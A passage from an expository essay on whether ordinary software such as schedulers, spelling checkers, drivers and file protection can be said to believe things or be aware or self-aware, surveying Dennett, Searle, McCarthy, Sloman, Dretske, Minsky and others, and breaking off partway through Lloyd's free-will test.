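The best-known name for this way of treating a system is the *intentional stance*, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. McCarthy summarises it as one of three attitudes people can take towards something they want to understand. In the *physical stance*, they predict its behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, they predict its behaviour from its purpose. Someone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or microchips, but they need the physical stance to repair a broken one. In the intentional stance, people ascribe beliefs and goals to the system and expect it to do whatever it believes will achieve its goals.

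All three stances work on a scheduler. A physicist could in principle follow the voltages. An engineer who knows the selection rule can predict which task will run next. A user who knows neither can still say that the system wants to give everyone a fair turn and thinks this program has had one. For the four test programs, the design stance usually gives the most precise predictions, since engineers can read the code. But with Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer, even someone who has the code may predict its moves best by asking which move a good player would choose.

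Dennett argued that if we can reliably predict what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the system really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that a lectern would then count as having beliefs and wanting to stay where it is. Dennett replied that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern predicts nothing that we could not predict without doing so. McCarthy's economy criterion excludes stones on similar grounds.

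The two disagree about how to define a machine's beliefs. McCarthy distrusted definitions based only on behaviour, because one mental state can hide another, as when someone thinks you are stupid but is too polite to say so. He wanted to define beliefs by the machine's internal states, and to judge the definition by the whole pattern of beliefs and goals that resulted.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. The paper is famous for its "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

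Searle quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats and asked readers to consider that the "hunk of metal on the wall" might have beliefs in exactly the sense that their spouses and children do. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. But he pointed out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that nothing like this is true of a thermostat. He added that if beliefs are everywhere, a theory of them cannot explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

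Searle also held that people talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms borrowed from our own minds. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but this is a metaphor. Philosophers use *intentionality* for the property of being about something, as a belief about the weather is. In Searle's view, the apparent intentionality of computers exists only in the minds of the people who program and use them. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, and call the kind that people's own thoughts have *original*. In a later reply to critics, Searle compared the thermostat to the sentence "Es regnet", which means that it is raining only because German speakers use it to mean that.

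McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. In his view, the notion of belief is useful only for systems about which "someone's knowledge can best be expressed" by ascribing beliefs that meet the criteria. A thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when an adult tells a child that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy is right about his original wording, which concerned machines "capable of problem solving performance" and so gave no reason to include light switches.

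McCarthy's answer also helps Searle. If saying that a thermostat has beliefs is proper because it suits what a child knows, then whether it is proper depends partly on the child, and an engineer looking at the same thermostat has no need to say it. McCarthy would reply that we ascribe beliefs to people for the same reason, to predict and explain what we cannot work out in detail. Searle had already rejected this comparison, because he thought the issue was what we attribute to other people when we say they have beliefs, not how we know that they have them.

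Another possible reply is that a thermostat's reading does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The metal strip inside it bends as the air warms, and the heating goes off even if everyone in the house has forgotten what the thermostat is for. A defender of Searle can grant this and ask what makes the reading false when a child holds a candle to the thermostat. The strip is responding correctly to the hot air around it. The reading is wrong only because people gave the thermostat the job of tracking the room's temperature. Dennett responded that human brains got their jobs from natural selection, so human intentionality is derived too. If he is right, people and thermostats still differ enormously in complexity and flexibility, but not in whether their intentionality is derived.

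Searle and McCarthy agreed about how a thermostat works but disagreed about whether states with such limited roles deserve the name "belief", so more facts about thermostats would not end their dispute. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's recollection of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave the same three as in the 1979 paper.

Showing that a machine has beliefs would not settle whether it has experience. Searle's later work ties understanding closely to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject this link could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. They could say the same about belief.

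### What engineers mean by "aware"

In their documentation, engineers seldom write that a program "believes" something, but they often call software "aware". They usually put "aware" after the name of the thing the software takes into account.

*Context-aware* software adjusts to its user's circumstances, such as location, time of day or current activity. For example, a phone may silence calls while its owner is driving. *Energy-aware* scheduling in Linux is meant for devices, such as phones, that combine fast processors with slower ones that use less power. When a task is ready to run, the scheduler estimates where it would use the least extra energy, based on a table of roughly how much power each kind of processor uses at each speed. *NUMA-aware* software is designed for large computers with "non-uniform memory access", where each processor can reach some parts of memory faster than others.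 It tries to keep data close to the processor that uses it. Software that is not NUMA-aware still gives the right answers on these computers, but it may be slower.

An engineer who calls a program "X-aware" means that X affects what the program does in a suitable way. The term does not imply that the program notices X as a person would, or understands X more broadly. The energy-aware scheduler's table contains nothing about electricity bills or remaining battery charge. If the figures in the table are wrong, the scheduler will keep placing tasks badly.

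Sometimes the running program doesn't even contain the information. A programmer may write a *cache-aware* method by choosing block sizes to suit the cache, or fast memory, of a particular processor. The finished program may then contain only a fixed number and nothing that connects it to the cache. Such a program fits Searle's description well, since it is the programmer who knows about the cache. Computer scientists use the matching term *cache-oblivious* for a method designed to work well with caches of any size without being given the size.

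Moving a program to a different computer can show in what sense it is "aware". A NUMA-aware program that checks the layout of memory when it starts will adapt to the new machine, but one with the old layout written into its code will not. Under McCarthy's criteria, there is more reason to ascribe a belief about the layout to the program that checks, because its state changes in response to an observation.

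### McDermott's warning

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, published three years before McCarthy's paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) warned colleagues about the names they gave to parts of their programs. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what needs proving and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He called such labels *wishful mnemonics* and advised naming the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

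*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. If you rename the second label G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073. The English words had made the program seem to contain knowledge about minds.

McDermott's test works on ordinary software too. If someone renamed the scheduler's "lag" G0034, an engineer could still discover that it measures how much processor time a task is owed, because the formula and the code that uses it would be unchanged. The word "fair" in the name of the old Completely Fair Scheduler passes in a limited sense, because the code divides time in proportion to weights, but nothing in the code shows whether the weights themselves are fair. "Energy-aware" also passes if it means only that estimates of power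 affect where tasks run.

Mitchell applies the warning to more recent claims, including IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages" and a remark by David Silver, who led research on the Go program AlphaGo, that AlphaGo did not think it would win until towards the end of a game. Mitchell accepts that researchers may intend such phrases as shorthand, but argues that they can mislead the public and unconsciously influence experts. IBM's claim is worse because "understands context and nuance" could mean almost anything, whereas Silver's remark has a fairly precise translation, since AlphaGo calculated an estimate of its chance of winning and used it to choose moves.

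McCarthy's method partly guards against wishful naming, because his predicate is just the letter B, and no one can read B as "believes" until a machine meets the criteria. But McDermott's test cannot settle Searle's complaint, because someone could agree that a thermostat meets every criterion for B and still deny that the criteria define belief.

### From a good prediction to a conclusion

People can find it helpful to ascribe mental states to something even when the ascription is false. McCarthy recalls that people once explained lightning striking a church as a sign of God's displeasure or an attack by evil spirits, and tried to prevent it by placating God or exorcising the spirits. Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod worked better, although it took about a hundred years to win out over prayer. An ascription counts as evidence only if it predicts what happens better than guesswork or habit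 would.

When an ascription to a program passes that test, it is probably because something in the program carries the relevant information and affects what the program does. Suppose a repairer guesses that the system believes a user's quota is exhausted, raises the quota and sees the program run. The repairer now has good reason to expect that the system contains a quota record and code that consults it, though reading the code would be stronger evidence. A system with such a record and such code has functional awareness in a very undemanding sense.

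The success of the prediction does not show that the system has the concept of a quota, or that this account of its beliefs is the only one that would work this well. It also is not evidence of phenomenal consciousness. We can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is too cold, and the prediction would be just as good whether or not the thermostat experiences anything.

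An expert's ability to explain a machine without mentioning beliefs also doesn't show that the machine has none. Searle came close to arguing otherwise when he discussed a robot that behaves just like a person. He held that we would stop ascribing intentionality to it if we could explain its behaviour in some other way, especially if we knew that it ran a formal program. But McCarthy thought that mental descriptions might never be strictly necessary even for people. A scientist who could calculate everything that happens in a human brain might predict what the person will do without mentioning a single belief, and few would conclude that the person had none. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that produce real beliefs and that programs lack these powers. Successful predictions can't confirm or refute this claim, because it is about what a system must be made of to have beliefs.

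## Is having and using information about something enough to be aware of it?

Some definitions of awareness are so broad that most ordinary software meets them. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley counted having information about something, or being able to acquire it, as one kind of awareness, and they said a housefly has it. A fly that takes off as a hand comes down has information about something approaching and uses it to escape. It can do this without thinking about hands or itself.

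Being "able to acquire" information, as the definition puts it, is a less plausible standard for awareness than already having the information and using it. Anyone with a phone can find out the population of Peru, but few people are aware of it. Likewise, the file-protection system was able to detect a forbidden request long before Ben made one, when there was nothing yet for it to be aware of.

### Forbidden requests

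Sloman and Chrisley asked whether a file-protection system is conscious of attempts to violate permissions, and they declined to answer yes or no. In their view, consciousness is a *cluster concept*, a label for a loose collection of abilities. People agree about a healthy adult, who has nearly all of these abilities, and about a stone, which has none. A fly or a program may have a few, and then the meaning of "conscious" does not determine whether the word applies, so it is more useful to ask which abilities the thing has.

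When Ben tries to save a change to Ana's salaries file, the system detects that the permissions don't allow it and refuses his request. It has no record of what Ben was trying to do, and it treats a slip of the mouse and an attempted fraud in the same way. It doesn't become stricter after a hundred refusals. By contrast, Fail2ban, a program that many administrators run on Linux servers, counts the failed logins from each network address in the server's logs and temporarily blocks an address that has too many. "Conscious of attempts to break in" fits Fail2ban a little better than it fits the permission check, and it fits a suspicious administrator much better than either.

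Someone who takes "awareness" to mean phenomenal consciousness will find this evasive, since there either is or isn't something it is like to refuse Ben's request. Sloman thinks the question of whether there is something it is like is confused. Readers who disagree with him can still accept the advice about abilities, because engineers can check whether a system has them.

### A word like "efficient"

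Sloman calls "conscious" *polymorphic*, meaning that what being conscious requires depends on who is conscious of what. He compares it to "efficient". An efficient lawnmower cuts a lot of grass for little fuel, and an efficient proof reaches its conclusion in few steps. No shared physical feature makes them both efficient. But in both cases the word means getting a job done with little waste, so it isn't ambiguous the way "bank" is.

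The question "Is a fly conscious?" is incomplete until someone adds "of what?" Being conscious of a wasp on your arm takes little more than working skin or eyes, and a fly might manage something like that. Being conscious that a colleague resents your promotion requires an understanding of jobs and other people's feelings, which a fly cannot have. Similarly, a dictionary-based spelling checker may be aware that "acress" is not a word, but it cannot be aware of the mistake in "fifteen minuets", because "minuets" is a word.

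If the requirements for awareness vary with the case, someone could defend any claim of awareness by saying that the thing is aware in its own way. Claims of efficiency avoid this problem because they can be false, as when a lawnmower burns too much fuel. Awareness presumably always involves having information and using it, so a claim of awareness should be rejected when the information is missing or makes no difference. For example, if a computer checks Ben's permissions but grants his request whatever the result, the claim that it is aware of his permissions should be rejected because the information makes no difference.

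### Three layers

Sloman and Chrisley explain the different kinds of awareness in terms of a mind's *architecture*, meaning its parts and how they work together. Their scheme has three layers, which all operate at once in people.

| Layer | What it does | Example in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds directly to conditions as they arise | Blinking when something flies at the eye |
| Deliberative | Builds descriptions of things that are not so, or not yet so, and compares them | Working out which train to catch |
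| Meta-management | Monitors, evaluates and redirects the person's own mental processes | Realising that one has read a page without taking it in |

A housefly may have only the first, reactive layer. The device driver certainly has only that layer, since it reads the printer's status and either sends the next character or doesn't. File protection is also reactive, because it checks Ben's request against the rules without considering what he might do with the file.

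The scheduler is mostly reactive, because it compares figures for tasks that are actually waiting. Energy-aware scheduling goes slightly further, because it compares places where a task could run, and the task will be put in at most one of them.

The spelling checker is the hardest to classify. It tries about 340 strings as corrections of "acress", and almost none of them are in the document, so its search for the best one is a small-scale form of deliberation. But the alternatives all have the same simple form, and the checker never works out what would follow from choosing one. A person deciding which train to catch, by contrast, can think about missing the connection, and then about where they would spend the night if they did.

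None of the four has much of a meta-management layer, although other programs monitor themselves a good deal more.

### Keeping one's balance

In earlier work, Sloman himself described how a person can have and use information without being conscious of it. Standing upright takes constant small corrections, and the brain bases some of them on *optical flow*, the pattern of movement across the eye. When someone sways forwards, the image of the surroundings expands slightly, and when they sway backwards, it shrinks. The brain detects the change and adjusts the leg muscles, while the person is conscious of the room but not of the optical flow.

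In the 1970s, the psychologist David Lee and colleagues tested this by standing people on a solid floor in a small room whose walls could swing. When the walls moved, toddlers often fell over. Adults swayed along with the walls, often without noticing that anything had moved.

If having and using information were enough for consciousness in the everyday sense, these people would have been conscious of the flow. A defender of the low standard can reply that the part of the brain that controls balance was aware of the flow, though the person was not. This sounds odd, perhaps because two of a person's three layers, the deliberative and meta-management layers, never receive the information about flow, so most of what we think of as the person is uninformed. If a fly has only a reactive layer, it has no other layers that the information guiding its escape could fail to reach.

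A scheduler, like the balance mechanism, is one part of a larger system and uses its information for a narrow purpose. But it has no higher layer that the information fails to reach, and in that respect it resembles the fly. We can therefore treat the scheduler, considered alone, as a very simple fly. We should be more hesitant to treat the whole operating system this way, because most of it never receives the scheduler's figures, the printer's status, or the result of a permission check.

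### Information that can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that one thing can carry information about another without representing it. Smoke carries information about fire because of a reliable natural connection between them. Dretske called this *natural meaning*, and it cannot be false. If a stage machine produces the smoke, that smoke does not mean fire.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2010) explains Dretske's next step with a doorbell that rings because of a fault. The ringing does not naturally mean that someone has pushed the button, but we treat it as a false signal because the doorbell's function is to indicate that someone has. Dretske called this second kind of meaning *functional meaning*. On this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark has "it's dark" as its content, as *Dretske on naturalizing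 the mind* summarises the idea, and it keeps that content when it occurs by mistake in daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that philosophers pay much attention to such mistakes because the distinction between correct and incorrect is arguably central to representation.

Adding Dretske's requirement to the low standard rules out many things. For example, a processor gets hotter when it has more to do, so its temperature carries information about how busy the computer is. But the temperature does not normally have the function of indicating this, so it cannot be wrong. The driver's out-of-paper signal and the metal strip in a thermostat do have such a function, so both can be wrong.

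People gave doorbells, thermostats and printers their functions, so Searle would say that their intentionality is only derived. Dretske looked for functions that do not depend on anyone's purposes, and found them in evolution and learning. One of his examples was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these point it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If it is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets send it up to its death. One could say that they misrepresent the direction of safe water, or that their function is only to indicate magnetic north, which they did correctly. The meaning of a software signal is clearer, because a printer's manufacturer can state that it means "no paper" and not merely "a small lever has dropped".

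Some programs come closer than others to acquiring functions without a designer. An engineer decided what every table in a dictionary-based spelling checker was for. Training a neural network strengthens whatever internal patterns help it predict words, and nobody decides in advance what each pattern should track. This resembles Dretske's account of learning, in which a state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. People still choose the goal of the training, so a critic can argue that these functions are also derived from human purposes, only less directly.

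Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails. A state can have the function of indicating something but correlate poorly with it. For example, a rabbit's alarm at passing shadows may have the function of indicating hawks even if nine in ten of those shadows are harmless.

Even if Dretske is right about representation, the mechanism that uses optical flow for balance meets his requirement without making people conscious of the flow. It has a function, since it presumably evolved to detect swaying, and it can misrepresent, since in the swinging room it indicated swaying that had not happened. Dretske's requirement helps specify what a program's information is about, but some further condition would be needed to make the person, or the program, conscious of it.

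### Thermostats and sleeping dogs

Bob Doyle sets an even lower standard in *Consciousness*, on his website Information Philosopher. He defines consciousness as a property of an entity that interacts with the information in its environment and in itself, especially by reacting to changes. He accepts that even a thermostat is "in a minimal sense conscious" of changes around it. All four programs easily meet this standard, and Doyle suggests that the definition may also apply to organs and to organelles, the working parts of a cell.

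Most people do not think that their liver is conscious. Philosophers call it *overgeneration* when a criterion counts things as conscious that most people think are not. This objection is not decisive, since most people might be wrong, and Doyle claims only that the thermostat is conscious in a minimal sense. But the definition also has trouble with sleeping animals. Doyle says that an animal in deep sleep is not conscious because it ignores changes in its environment. Yet a sleeping dog still breathes harder when carbon dioxide builds up in its blood, and a loud enough noise will wake it. If reacting to temperature is enough for the thermostat to be conscious, reacting to carbon dioxide should be enough for the dog.

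Doyle separates higher forms of consciousness into four levels. At the instinctive level, an animal's reactions are inherited; at the learned level, past experience guides its choices; at the predictive level, it can imagine consequences; and at the reflective level, it deliberates about values. A spelling checker that updates its error frequencies from past corrections does something like learning, and a chess computer does something like prediction. However, Doyle models the mind as a recorder, explicitly not as a digital computer. The recorder stores experiences together with the feelings that accompanied them, and plays both back when something similar happens. A spelling checker stores counts and, as far as anyone can tell, has no feelings to store with them, so although it meets Doyle's basic definition, it doesn't fit the model that the four levels belong to.

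### Knowing one truth

Ravuri (2011), in *Foundations for Understanding and Building Conscious Systems using Stable Parallel Looped Dynamics*, proposes that a system is minimally conscious if and only if it knows at least one truth. By McCarthy's rules, a thermostat in a cold room believes that the room is too cold, and the belief is true. If a true belief from a working thermometer counts as knowledge, the thermostat knows one truth and is minimally conscious by this definition.

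Ravuri's theory requires much more. It defines a truth as a representation that stays much the same over time and under many variations, as your idea of a table does while you walk round it. The brain represents the table by loops of activity that start up whichever side of it you see. To know that the table is there, the brain must also have a dense network of such loops, which Ravuri calls a membrane, that keeps itself active as a whole. Its representation of the table must connect to the membrane by a path along which the system always has some expectation of what comes next. In Ravuri's example, a listener who hears "I like to" can expect "play" or "eat", but after "pizza to" the listener has no idea how to go on. Ravuri concludes that nothing can know just one truth, because a system knows either a whole membrane of them or none.

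A spelling checker that counts how often words appear next to each other has the expectations. Its tables contain many likely successors to "like to" and probably none to "pizza to". But it has no membrane, because its dictionary does nothing between look-ups. An operating system is more active, since its drivers and scheduler constantly trigger one another. Nobody can say whether that is enough, because Ravuri leaves the building of a membrane to later papers and describes the threshold in terms of brain waves above 30 cycles a second.

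The argument for the definition is weak. Ravuri observes that people in states such as deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma know nothing. But a sleeping doctor still knows anatomy, in the usual sense of "know". The observation is true only if knowing means consciously knowing, and then the definition depends on consciousness, which is what Ravuri set out to explain. Ravuri also counts newborn babies among the unconscious or less conscious cases, and holds that an infant's membrane "pops in and out of existence". It is hard to accept that a baby is conscious only now and then, just as it is hard to accept that a thermostat is conscious of the cold.

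### Complete information about one's own parts

The computer scientists Jiří Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen approached the subject as a problem of safe design. Their *Finite State Machines with Feedback* (2019) defined *minimal machine consciousness* for an abstract kind of machine. *Towards Minimally Conscious Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applied the concept to computers that control physical things, such as lifts, pacemakers and aircraft.

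In their design, each sensor sends a reading together with a grade for how accurate the reading is, and each motor reports whether it managed to do what it was told. A control unit collects all of this at once, works out how things are going, chooses its next actions and broadcasts its new state to every part. Such a system is minimally conscious if it meets four conditions:

- **Self-knowledge:** it has complete knowledge of its current state and of the data from all its sensors, motors and other connections.
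- **Self-monitoring:** it has complete information, over time, about how well its sensors and motors are working and about its situation.
- **Self-awareness:** its behaviour unambiguously reflects that information, and it registers the changes that it causes.
- **Self-informing:** it broadcasts its state to all its parts whenever the state changes.

A car meets the last condition better if a low-fuel reading reaches the navigation system, which can then direct the driver to a petrol station. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also discuss Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018 after a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. They argue that the necessary information was available but did not reach every part of the system, in which they include the pilots.

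Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call any system that fails one of their four conditions a "zombie". Philosophers normally use the word for an imaginary being that is just like a person but has no conscious experience. McCarthy's heating system was a zombie in the first sense, because its controller never detected that the valve was stuck. The printer driver does better, since the printer reports back after each character. But the driver has no measure of how reliable the out-of-paper signal is, so it cannot distinguish an empty tray from a bad cable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen knew of no system that engineers had designed to meet all four conditions. They thought the smartphone came closest, because its status bar shows the strength of each signal and the state of the battery.

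The word "complete" makes these conditions far from minimal, and people do not meet them. Each human eye has a blind spot where it detects nothing, and most people never notice it. Yet Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that the conditions are met by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, in which a control unit reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine's parts never fail, so complete information about them is easy to have. But it is hard to see how the machine would recognise itself as distinct from other things, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen include in self-awareness. A definition that counts a Turing machine as aware but excludes people is not a good guide to awareness.

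Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's test has the same weakness. An engineer interferes with the system's sensors and motors and sees whether it carries on sensibly. If it behaves erratically, the test classes it as a zombie. This is a good way to find dangerous faults in an aircraft, but a person with vertigo would fail while being acutely conscious of the room spinning. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use "consciousness" for a kind of reliability and are not trying to detect experience. They want tools that cannot suffer.

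### Verdicts on the four programs

The most useful of these low standards combines Sloman and Chrisley's with Dretske's. In this minimal sense, a program is aware of something if it has a record whose function is to indicate that thing, and the record affects what the program does.

The spelling checker is aware that "acress" is missing from its dictionary and that "actress" is a likely replacement, though it can be wrong about the latter. It is not aware of what the sentence means or that there is a writer.

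The scheduler is aware of how much processor time each task has had, but not of what any task is for. Its record of that time can be wrong. On a rented cloud computer, Linux often runs inside a virtual machine that the physical computer pauses from time to time. Unless the scheduler receives a report of the pause, it may count the pause as processor time the task used.

The device driver is aware of whether the printer is ready, busy or out of paper, but it is not aware of a fire, even if it logs that the printer is on fire.

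The file-protection system is aware of which account a request comes from and whether the permissions allow it. It is aware of an attempt to violate permissions only if "attempt" means a request that breaks the stored rules, so it is not aware of a thief who has logged in with a stolen password.

A thermostat also passes, because its metal strip has the function of indicating the room's temperature and the heating depends on what the strip indicates. Anyone who accepts the other four verdicts therefore has to accept that a thermostat is aware of the cold.

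## Does a program that monitors itself count as self-aware?

On a literal reading, nearly every program is self-aware, although being aware of oneself sounds harder than being aware of a printer. Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, reached this conclusion through a series of simpler and simpler examples.

People introspect when they tell an optician that two coloured patches look the same to them, or when they realise that they are bored. In both cases they use information about their own internal states. A feedback loop also does this when it compares a signal with an expected value and changes what it does next. A program that makes plans has to check whether its unfinished plan reaches the goal and, if not, which steps it could add. Even a test of whether two registers (tiny stores inside the processor) hold the same number uses information about the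 machine's internal state. Any program that does more than follow a fixed sequence contains tests like this. So if using such information is introspection, and introspection is self-consciousness, every non-trivial program is self-conscious, and so is every living thing.

Sloman did not accept this conclusion, because the information in these examples is short-lived and too detailed. The spelling checker discards its comparison of the scores for "across" and "actress" once it has used it, so it cannot detect that close scores have become more common. To know that it is working on a hard problem, or that it has made no progress, a system would have to combine many small facts into a summary, store the summary and be able to use it for different purposes.

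In Sloman's account, non-trivial introspection requires one part of a system to observe other parts while they work. The observing part needs concepts for fairly high-level states, such as being stuck, and must store its observations in a lasting form. A spelling checker would meet these requirements if it detected that it was rejecting most of the words on a page, inferred that its dictionary was wrong for the text, and tried another. Some word processors switch dictionaries when the language changes, but they detect the change by examining the text, not by detecting their own failure.

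Meta-management, the third of Sloman's layers, adds control to passive self-observation. For example, a system may use what it observes to speed up a process, abandon it or turn its attention elsewhere. No system can observe and control everything in itself, because the observer would then need an observer of its own, and so on without end.

Sloman's paper also argues that consciousness is too ill-defined to be worth discussing in science, and that once researchers have explained all of a mind's abilities, they will have nothing left to explain about consciousness. McDermott (2009), in *What Does A Sloman Want?*, agreed that the notion is a muddle, but asked how researchers who cannot agree on what consciousness is can be sure that they are not working on it. He also complained that Sloman went on to describe what a robot would need before it could start thinking about the qualities of its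 own experience, which is the kind of claim Sloman had told others not to make. This complaint does not affect the requirements for introspection, which Sloman stated without using the word "consciousness".

### Operating systems and insects

In April 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a workshop in Washington on self-aware computers. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, distinguish three things a system might have:

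- **Explicit self-awareness:** a full model of itself, covering such things as its history, abilities, goals and knowledge. Its general reasoning can use the model, and it can communicate what the model contains.
- **Self-monitoring:** the ability to track, evaluate and adjust its own internal processes for a purpose. A system can do this without any general reasoning.
- **Self-explanation:** the ability to recount and justify its actions and conclusions.

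Their examples of self-monitoring without general reasoning are operating systems and insects. Linux fits the description well. When it runs out of memory and cannot free enough, it scores each process, mainly by how much memory the process uses, and normally ends the one with the highest score. It also monitors itself for failures. It uses a regular timer to check whether a processor has been stuck in the operating system's own code for more than about 20 seconds without letting other tasks run, and logs a warning if one has.

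Amir and colleagues use an example from McCarthy to show what explicit self-awareness would add. A fish cannot review its past swimming to swim better next time, take lessons from a more experienced fish, or think about designing a better fish. A self-aware swimming robot could do all three. Linux is like the fish. Engineers, not Linux itself, reviewed how the Completely Fair Scheduler had performed and designed its replacement.

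The workshop also discussed systems that seemed to go further. CASSIE, from the State University of New York at Buffalo, had a symbol for itself and beliefs about itself and others, and it could report its past actions in the correct tense. Cycorp's KRAKEN questioned people to add to a large store of general knowledge. Early versions had no information about why they were asking a question and could not detect that their questions were annoying the user, so Cycorp began giving KRAKEN a record of the whole conversation in a form it could reason about.

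In 2004 no system could both explain what it had meant by an earlier remark and judge when an explanation was appropriate. Chatbots built on language models now do both every day. Users cannot tell from the wording alone whether a chatbot is consulting a model of itself or simply continuing the conversation plausibly, and only the first would be explicit self-awareness.

### Better records than people have

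People have poor access to what goes on in their own minds, but a programmer can let a program read any part of its own memory. For this reason, McCarthy (2004) thought in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that programs could have much greater powers of self-awareness than people. Linux already gives programs some of this access through a file called /proc/self/status, where a program can read facts about itself, including how much memory it is using and how often the scheduler has taken the processor away from it. A spelling checker could read this file, but it doesn't need the information to check spelling.

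McCarthy looked for cases in which self-awareness would be useful. For example, a reasoning program might pass part of its work to a theorem prover. The reasoning program could then check the prover's results and, if it found too many repeats, restart the prover with tighter restrictions.

McCarthy also considered an operating system that checks whether a user is generating possible passwords, but he had doubts about this example because the system could do the checking in the code that handles each request, without a separate inspector. File protection works this way, so his doubt applies to it too. He was more willing to see a simple form of self-awareness in programs that a clock signal starts at regular intervals, which is how Linux's check for stuck processors runs. But he added that all the uses he knew of were trivial.

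He saw little use in a machine's being aware that it is aware. It would be more useful for the machine to know what it will notice. McCarthy wrote one example as

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

This means that in situation s, the machine knows that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. If a sensor breaks, the machine may instead know that its battery could be low without its being aware of it. The printer driver knows neither of these things about its out-of-paper signal.

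In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested that a machine could in principle be more conscious than any person, and conscious in a better way. He thought people are only slightly self-aware, because most of what they believe about their own minds is guesswork. Designers could give a machine ways to examine its own mechanisms while it works. The machine might not be fast enough to keep up with itself, but it could solve this by keeping records. Minsky used "consciousness" to mean insight into one's own workings, so his claim does not imply that such a machine would have richer experiences than a person, or any at all.

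Sixteen years later, Minsky (1998), in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, said that some programs already kept better records of what they had been doing than people do, but had no good ways of using them. For example, an engineer can have Linux record every system call that a spelling checker makes, which gives a far more complete account than anyone could give of a minute's thinking, but the checker never uses this record. If awareness requires that a record affect what the program does, the spelling checker is not aware of what the log contains, though an engineer who reads it is.

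### Self-aware computing

Some engineers build systems that use records of this kind. *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity* (Valitutti and Trautteur, 2017) describes *self-aware computing* as the study of systems that gather and maintain knowledge about themselves and use it to adapt while running. Engineers in the field often distinguish five levels of self-awareness, adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of how people know themselves.

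| Level | What the system has information about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Events, as they happen | A driver responds to a signal from the printer |
| Interaction | How its own actions and its surroundings affect each other | A program sending data slows down when its own traffic may be clogging the network |
| Time | What has happened and what is likely to happen | A web service starts extra computers before the usual morning rush |
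| Goal | Its current goals and limits, which may change | A data centre's controller trades speed against a new limit on electricity |
| Meta-self | Its own awareness at the other levels | A camera network stops predicting people's movements when the predictions are not worth their cost |

A thermostat reaches the first level, which hardly involves a self. A system at the last level comes closer to what Sloman required, because it evaluates how well one of its own processes is working and intervenes.

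The University of Maryland's Meta-Cognitive Loop is a method for adding this kind of monitoring to an existing program. The loop watches for departures from the program's expectations, assesses the kind of problem, applies a remedy and keeps watching. In one study, researchers added a minimal version to standard reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Such programs usually recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change, and Amir and colleagues report that the loop improved their performance significantly. This is good evidence that self-monitoring is useful, but not that the programs had explicit self-awareness. Amir and colleagues note that a system can be adaptable and robust without explicit self-awareness.

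Many programming languages also have features called "introspection" and "reflection". In Java, for instance, a running program can use introspection to find out what type of object it is dealing with, and reflection to manipulate such objects as well. Valitutti and Trautteur object that a program uses these features only at particular moments. They wanted a program to examine itself at every step, so they modified an *interpreter*, a program that runs another program one instruction at a time. They describe the modification in stages:

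1. The interpreter notes the code of each instruction as it runs, as programmers' debugging tools do.
2. It also runs each instruction a second time, which creates a copy of the program running alongside the original.
3. It adds extra instructions to the copy.
4. The extra instructions examine the code of the whole original program.

They built a small working version in the programming language Lisp. At the last stage, the program as a whole has complete and constant access to its own code. But Sloman's complaint about low-level information still applies, because a list of instructions does not include the fact that the program is stuck. Someone would have to add a part to infer that from the list.

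### Can an operating system believe that it has free will?

People often connect self-awareness with the sense of choosing freely. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argued that an operating system meets the conditions for having this sense. The physicist Seth Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a *decider*, meaning anything that takes in information and issues decisions, asks about itself:

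1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
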